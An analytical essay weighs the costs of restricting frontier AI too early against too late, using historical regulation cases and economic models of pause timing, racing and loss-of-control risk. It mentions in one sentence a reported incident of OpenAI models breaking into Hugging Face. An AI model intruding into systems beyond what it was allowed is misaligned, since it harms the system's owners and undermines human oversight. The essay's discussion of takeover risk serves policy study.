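People who fear premature rules cite encryption and Britain's early laws on motor vehicles. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Lawmakers had real dangers in mind, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. Steam engines weighing up to 14 tons were using narrow lanes, and some had caused fatal accidents. Carriage operators and railways also lobbied against a competitor. The rules became absurd once inventors built lighter cars, but Parliament kept the speed limit until 1896, when it raised it to 14 miles an hour.

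The dates suggest that these laws did less to end Britain's lead in cars than commentators often claim, and Lindsey does not try to prove that claim. Benz and Daimler introduced their petrol cars in Germany in the 1880s, so the laws could have held back petrol cars in Britain for only about ten years, though they may have discouraged lighter steam vehicles for longer. As with encryption, most of the damage came after the technology changed and lawmakers failed to revise the rules.

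Most of Lindsey's history, however, is about rules that were too weak. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Within three months Congress passed a law requiring inspectors to check that boilers were safe, but the law didn't define "safe". In 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress then set detailed standards but left local officials to enforce them. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded and killed about 1,700 people. Congress didn't create a national inspection service with the power to make and enforce rules until 1871.

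The food and drug law of 1906 had gaps too. Companies could not lie about a medicine's ingredients, but they could claim that it cured cancer. The government had to prove that a food additive might injure people before removing it.

Lindsey sees similar faults in S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered models that took both more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, regardless of their abilities. As computing gets cheaper, more models of a given size would cost less than $100 million and escape the bill. Dickinson and Frazier fear instead that a threshold will come to cover ordinary products, which can happen if it is based only on the amount of computing. Both kinds of threshold are poor measures of danger.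 The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3% of the bill's limit on calculations, yet on one benchmark it beat frontier models that were only a few months older.

Lindsey also objects that the bill left important details to a state agency and a new board. This objection is less convincing, because the 1838 law failed partly for lack of an agency to fill in the details, and the 1871 law worked by creating one.

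People who fear restricting AI too late cite lead, tobacco and ozone. Studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but cigarette companies spent decades disputing the evidence, and the FDA gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009. Lead and tobacco show the danger of letting companies judge the evidence against their own products, and AI developers hold much of the evidence about their models. But restricting cigarettes meant giving up few benefits, and tobacco companies denied the danger of their products, whereas some AI leaders publicise the danger of theirs. Ozone is the encouraging example, because governments agreed on a treaty before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic hole.

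### Would restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. Their government was meanwhile secretly building a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The moratorium's clean record therefore covers only open research. A country might cheat on an AI pause to gain a military advantage, which is a stronger motive than the publication a laboratory might have gained by breaking the moratorium.

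This is why many people oppose restricting AI in only one country. They argue that its rivals would carry on, so dangerous systems would still be built, but by less careful people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds versions of this argument in statements by Vice President Vance, Senator Ted Cruz, OpenAI and Google. In 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, and the American and Chinese governments both resist limits that might bind them more than their rival. The declaration from the first AI safety summit, in 2023, contained only one firm commitment, which was to meet again.

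According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the argument rests on three assumptions, all of them wrong:

1. **A lead lasts.** On a popular ranking that uses people's votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American private investment in AI in 2024 was more than ten times China's.
2. **Safety rules slow a country down enough to matter.** Chinese companies face rules too, and a security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. Good rules can also save time. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the average time to approval by 40%.
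3. **Getting there first makes a country safer.** If rivals can steal or copy a model within months, a country that skips safeguards to build it soon faces the same dangerous model in other hands.

The reply is strongest against the hope of a permanent lead. But people's votes show which answers they like, and a larger gap can remain in dangerous skills. In the July 2026 hacking test, the leading American models got much further than Kimi K3. Fast copying also limits what one country can achieve by pausing. If a lead of a few months is worth little, a country loses little by pausing for that long, but it delays the danger by only a few months.

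The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Baidu's six-month delay is long in such a fast-moving field, and supervised trials of financial products are very different from a pause in training. The safe decades after Asilomar are also weak evidence that risky research can continue safely under careful controls, because the feared danger was not real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* nevertheless presents Asilomar as proof of this.

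The rivalry argument is a serious objection to a long pause by one country but a weak objection to an inspection that takes a few days. It does not apply to a pause that rivals join and can verify.

Persuading rivals to join a restriction is hard. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let America keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning, and that a proposal that locks in one country's advantage is unlikely to look fair to its rivals. China could make the same objection to an AI pause that began while America was ahead and was restricting China's supply of chips. The ozone treaty eased a similar problem by giving poorer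 countries more time and money.

### Which cases are the better guide?

The early-restriction cases are the better guide to limits on research and on things that people can copy. If a government tried to recall a model after its developer published the weights, determined users would keep their copies and the burden would fall on law-abiding companies, much as happened with encryption. A ban on risky AI experiments could repeat the mistake of the 1976 NIH guidelines, which delayed the tests that showed the danger was not real.

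The late-restriction cases are the better guide where a few companies sell a product and hold most of the evidence about its harm, and that harm builds up slowly. Companion chatbots for children fit this well. Very large training runs fit it only in part. Few companies can afford them, and they depend on chips that governments can track, as the ozone treaty depended on a small number of factories. But a government that stopped them for years could give up benefits that have no substitute, whereas leaded petrol and CFC sprays had substitutes.

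None of the four main cases involved a danger that was real, fast and irreversible. Recombinant DNA would have posed such a danger if the biologists' fears had been right. Nuclear weapons come closest, and governments began negotiating limits on them only after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

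## How large is the asymmetry for frontier AI?

The historical cases can't show whether it would be worse to restrict frontier AI too early or too late. The asymmetry is the difference between the expected costs of these two mistakes. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate it with mathematical models, whose results differ mainly because of their starting assumptions.

### The two claims

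People who want early restriction argue that nobody could undo a catastrophe such as losing control of AI, whereas a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. People who want to wait reply that every year of delay means preventable deaths and lost growth, and that premature rules gain defenders and become hard to remove.

Under the heading "The Asymmetry of Costs", Sarma and colleagues compare preparing too late and too early for AI that can do most valuable work. If such AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators might respond chaotically. If governments prepare and it arrives only in 2050, they will have hired experts and built testing and monitoring systems too soon, but these would be useful anyway.

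However, money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups. Rules that discourage open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and limits on today's AI tools can hold back those that people use for defence.

The argument for acting early is convincing for preparation, which takes fairly few resources and rarely stops anyone from doing anything. It does not show that a ban or a long pause would also have small downsides. Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are worthwhile whenever advanced AI arrives, such as giving governments the expertise to test models, but a government that adopts them still has to decide when to restrict AI.

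### What would a delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that AI far more capable than people could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people it would have saved will die if it comes late. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

The analysis counts only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Building it immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

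(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%.

That threshold is high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60 = 33%. Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Later versions of the model therefore give less weight to each extra year as a life gets longer.

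The more useful part of the analysis is about timing. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety work would cut this to 18%. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. A person would then have an 80% chance of surviving a launch now and about the same chance (0.975 × 0.82) of living another year and surviving a launch then, so waiting a year barely changes their odds of survival.

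In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) asks a similar question about humanity as a whole, where the risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be a rational gamble.

A simple formula connects the two approaches. If safety work removes a share *s* of the remaining risk each year, and waiting costs a share *m* of what is at stake, the best time to launch is when the risk *p* has fallen to the point where

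*p* / (1 − *p*) = *m* / *s*.

With *s* at 10%, the results are:

| What a year of waiting costs | Launch when the risk falls to |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die, as Bostrom assumes | 20% |
| 0.76% of people die, the current world death rate | 7% |
| A 0.1% chance that something else destroys humanity (an invented figure) | 1% |

The death rate in Bostrom's model is about three times the current one because the model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, chosen to match an average of 40 remaining years. Actual deaths are concentrated among the old, and fewer than 1% of people will die next year. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as harmful as it would be. The error matters less for a delay of decades, because people who are young now would grow old during it.

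The last row is so much lower because it includes the interests of future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom left those interests out, and he warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timing overall also depends on other factors. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

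Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before releasing it. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on their results. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

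The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on how soon AI would start saving them. New treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If a one-year delay meant that AI prevented about 6 million fewer deaths, a tenth of the number worldwide each year, the loss would equal 0.08% of the world's population. The delay would then save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points.

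### How much risk is growth worth?

In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied the loss of economic growth. In his model, society decides how many years to use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone in any year. When society stops using the AI, people keep their higher incomes.

Suppose that the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's income. The answer then depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra income loses its value:

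| γ | Best number of years to use the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% |

With γ at 1, the model implies that society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, people soon have most of what money can give them and don't want to risk their lives for more. Economists commonly use both values and still dispute which is right, so the model can't determine how much risk to accept until that dispute is settled.

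Jones also considered AI that lowers death rates, which Bostrom notes greatly increases the risk worth taking. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but saving lives does not lose its value in the same way. Medical benefits are therefore the strongest argument against delay, and growth alone is a much weaker one.

### Do people learn by waiting or by using AI?

A delay can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn more about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that could spread to many industries and might cause a disaster. Some industries may be unable to give it up after adopting it. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

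For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 30% chance each year that the danger becomes apparent. The chance that it is dangerous falls to 15% after one year with no sign of danger, and to 4% after five. The best policy is to adopt the technology in a few industries at first and speed up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. A disaster would then do more harm in every industry that could no longer do without the technology. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. The 2023 working paper adds that a single rule for all industries would help but generally would not be enough.

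These results depend on the assumption that people learn about harms simply as time passes. In a 2025 paper in *Economic Policy*, the economist Joshua Gans assumed instead that people learn about AI's harms by using it, and he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A school, for example, cannot find out how chatbots affect its pupils until some of them use one. Slow adoption therefore delays the discovery of harm, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong. This is a good argument for trying out ordinary AI products but a poor one for systems that might cause an irreversible disaster, because people would learn of the danger too late to respond.

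Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. The regulator adjusts later caps as new information arrives. For example, the regulator might let companies double the computing power behind their largest models each year, but allow smaller increases if tests found new dangers.

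Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or loses less if it fails. Such a company will usually go as fast as the speed limit allows. If it chooses to go slower, it probably expects to learn something important by waiting, and society benefits from its caution too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows. They prove that no other policy does better than the speed limit in the worst case. Of the policies that do equally well, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a clearly better one.

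Their proof does not establish where the limit should be, which is what people disagree about. It also would not apply to a company more cautious than society, such as one that feared ruinous lawsuits.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, the lack of a disaster would be weak evidence about what a pause would have achieved, since nobody knows what researchers would have learned in those six months.

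### Does extra time make AI safer?

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this directly. In any month, the danger of catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of keeping the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger model, and *v* is the number of steps taken that month. *S* is safety knowledge, and adding about 0.7 to it halves both dangers.

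Slowing down does not reduce the number of steps needed to reach a given level of capability, but it does add months in which something can go wrong. An invented example shows what follows. A company takes ten steps, each with a danger of 3%, and every month adds another 1%. It can take a step every month or every two months:

| Share of later danger that each month of safety research removes | Total risk, one step a month | Total risk, one step every two months |
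|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 39% |
| 10% | 23% | 20% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% |

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the risk from 33% to 39%. Slowing down begins to lower the risk when each month of research removes a little over 5% of the later danger.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. About three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest. The company in the scenario uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

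One policy reduces the risk to 8% by learning first:

1. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger models.
2. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then develop AI at the original speed with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half.
3. It puts the other seven-eighths into safety research until it finishes in month 30, a year late.

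Customers get nothing until month 30. They lose all of the first two years' services but only 13% of the total value over five years, because Gan assumes that AI services will become far more valuable later. The 13% excludes any deaths that stronger AI could have prevented during the delay.

The 8% figure is based on one cautious assumption, that safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the same policy leaves a risk of 2%. A company confident of that higher productivity could instead learn for only seven and a half months, which would leave a risk of 8%. Customers would then lose 4.1% of services over five years, though still about half of those in the first two years.

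### Where do the numbers come from?

These risks are all estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay. The group also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that policy as a one-year pause and calculates that, for the risk to fall that far, each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

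The model's most important number therefore comes from a forecast of how well an untried policy would work. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are judgements and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

Misjudging the productivity of safety research has large consequences. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the danger below about 5% a month and delay AI by no more than a year. No policy can do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario. The policy of learning first can do both if research is at least 69% as productive. Gan does not know whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%.

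If safety research produces no knowledge, some restrictions increase the risk. A rule that cut capability research to 7.7% of computing power would delay the end of the scenario by a year and raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that made companies do their AI research with models 21 months old would raise the risk by 16.8 points, because it would slow them most in the final and most dangerous stage.

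An early pause is an exception. Even if nobody learned anything, a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by nearly five points, because the company's computing power would keep growing and it could get through the dangerous final stage faster later. But this assumes that rushing a step doesn't make it more dangerous. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project warn that a pause could backfire if unused computing power builds up and allows a sudden rush.

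### Should a pause come early or late?

Gan's main scenario favours a pause at the start. A one-year pause then, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn early protects them through every later stage.

Bostrom's late pause makes more sense if researchers can learn much more from stronger models. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause moves to about nine months in. A pause then gives a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Compared with the best-timed pause, pausing too early adds three percentage points of risk, while never pausing adds 48.

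A company could also make AI safer without slowing it down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers shifting computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months. That would lower the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. Customers would lose 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, but stronger models would arrive on time. This matters for the asymmetry because most objections to early restriction are about delay. But this approach also depends on safety research being productive.

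### Why does one company's restraint achieve little?

Gan's paper on racing, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three companies into the same scenario. A company that moves faster earns money sooner and is more likely to lead the market. It also adds to the danger for everyone, but it considers only the threat to its own business, which is about a third of the harm to the three companies together. A racing company would agree to a month's delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much danger as would justify it for all three.

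The results for different policies are:

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three companies race | 75% |
| One company almost stops capability research | 57% |
| All three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, but still race | 54% |
| All three follow the same limit on capability research | 6% |

When one of the three companies holds back, its rivals slow down only a little, cutting capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. One company's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of what a rule for all three would.

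Gan uses the third row to judge what the White House Accord might achieve. The accord's audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but the companies would still have their reasons for racing. In the model, companies race even harder when there is more safety research, which cancels part of the benefit. The model does not estimate how well the audits would work, but it suggests that making them compulsory would not slow the race either, unless the law also limited speed.

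If the risk at full speed is 25%, coordination is still worthwhile but less urgent. A common limit would cut the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing company would then accept a month's delay only if it removed about seven times as much danger as would justify the delay for all three companies.

The 6% risk is a poor guide to government policy because it depends on a common limit that extends the wait for AI from 18 months to 69. Gan chooses that limit to suit the three companies, without counting what customers lose from waiting or the chance that a foreign rival overtakes them. If the limit could delay AI by no more than a year, the risk would fall only to 47%, with safety research still at 5% of computing power. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The paper can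 therefore show how a race might produce that level of spending, but not that the race is the cause.

### What if the danger is smaller or progress is slower?

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5–10%. These estimates also cover futures in which AI develops slowly or carefully, so they should be lower than an estimate of the risk at full speed, but that cannot explain the whole gap.

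Delay can still be worthwhile if the risk is lower. If learning first removed the same share of the danger, it would lower a 5% risk to about 0.3%. Giving up 13% of five years of AI services would then be worthwhile if a catastrophe was at least three times as bad as losing all of those services. Almost anyone would say that permanently losing control of AI is worse than that. If the risk at full speed was only 0.1%, a catastrophe would have to be about 140 times as bad as losing all of those services to justify the delay. To reject the delay on these numbers, a sceptic has to argue that the risk is close to zero, that safety research would achieve little, or that the delay would do much more harm than the loss of services.

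Sarma and colleagues describe other sceptical researchers, who think current methods will reach fundamental limits, so that AI able to match people at most work will not arrive until the 2050s or later. They would concentrate on rules for today's narrower systems and avoid spending heavily to prepare for more powerful ones. Their position is harder to defend now that AI does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If they are right, though, governments can wait for much better evidence at little risk.

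Others accept that AI may improve quickly but expect businesses to take many years to adopt it. If so, the economic benefits of stronger models will arrive slowly with or without government restrictions, and a short pause would cost less than the growth models imply. But slow adoption would give little protection against an accident inside a laboratory, so scepticism about adoption can support a pause on building stronger models.

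### Which assumptions favour acting early?

Two people can agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about when to restrict AI, because the answer also depends on these questions:

| Question | Favours earlier restriction | Favours later restriction, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Does extra time make AI safer?** | Each month of safety research removes much of the later danger | Safety research achieves little, so delay mostly adds months of danger |
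| **Do lessons from current models apply to stronger ones?** | Mostly | Only partly, so a pause is more useful once stronger models exist |
| **How do people learn about the danger?** | By studying existing models as time passes | By building stronger models and using them widely |
| **Can people undo the harm?** | No | Yes, by withdrawing or repairing the system |
| **How likely is a catastrophe at full speed?** | At least a few percent | Close to zero |
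| **Whose interests count?** | Future generations as well as people alive now | Mainly people alive now, especially the old and the sick |
| **What would faster progress bring?** | Mostly higher incomes for people who are already well off | Treatments that soon save many lives |
| **How fast is AI improving?** | Too fast for evidence to keep up | Slowly enough to act on clear warnings |
| **Who has to obey?** | All the leading developers | One company or country, while its rivals continue |
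| **Can the government lift the restriction?** | Yes, as soon as evidence shows that it is unnecessary | No, because the rule would become entrenched |
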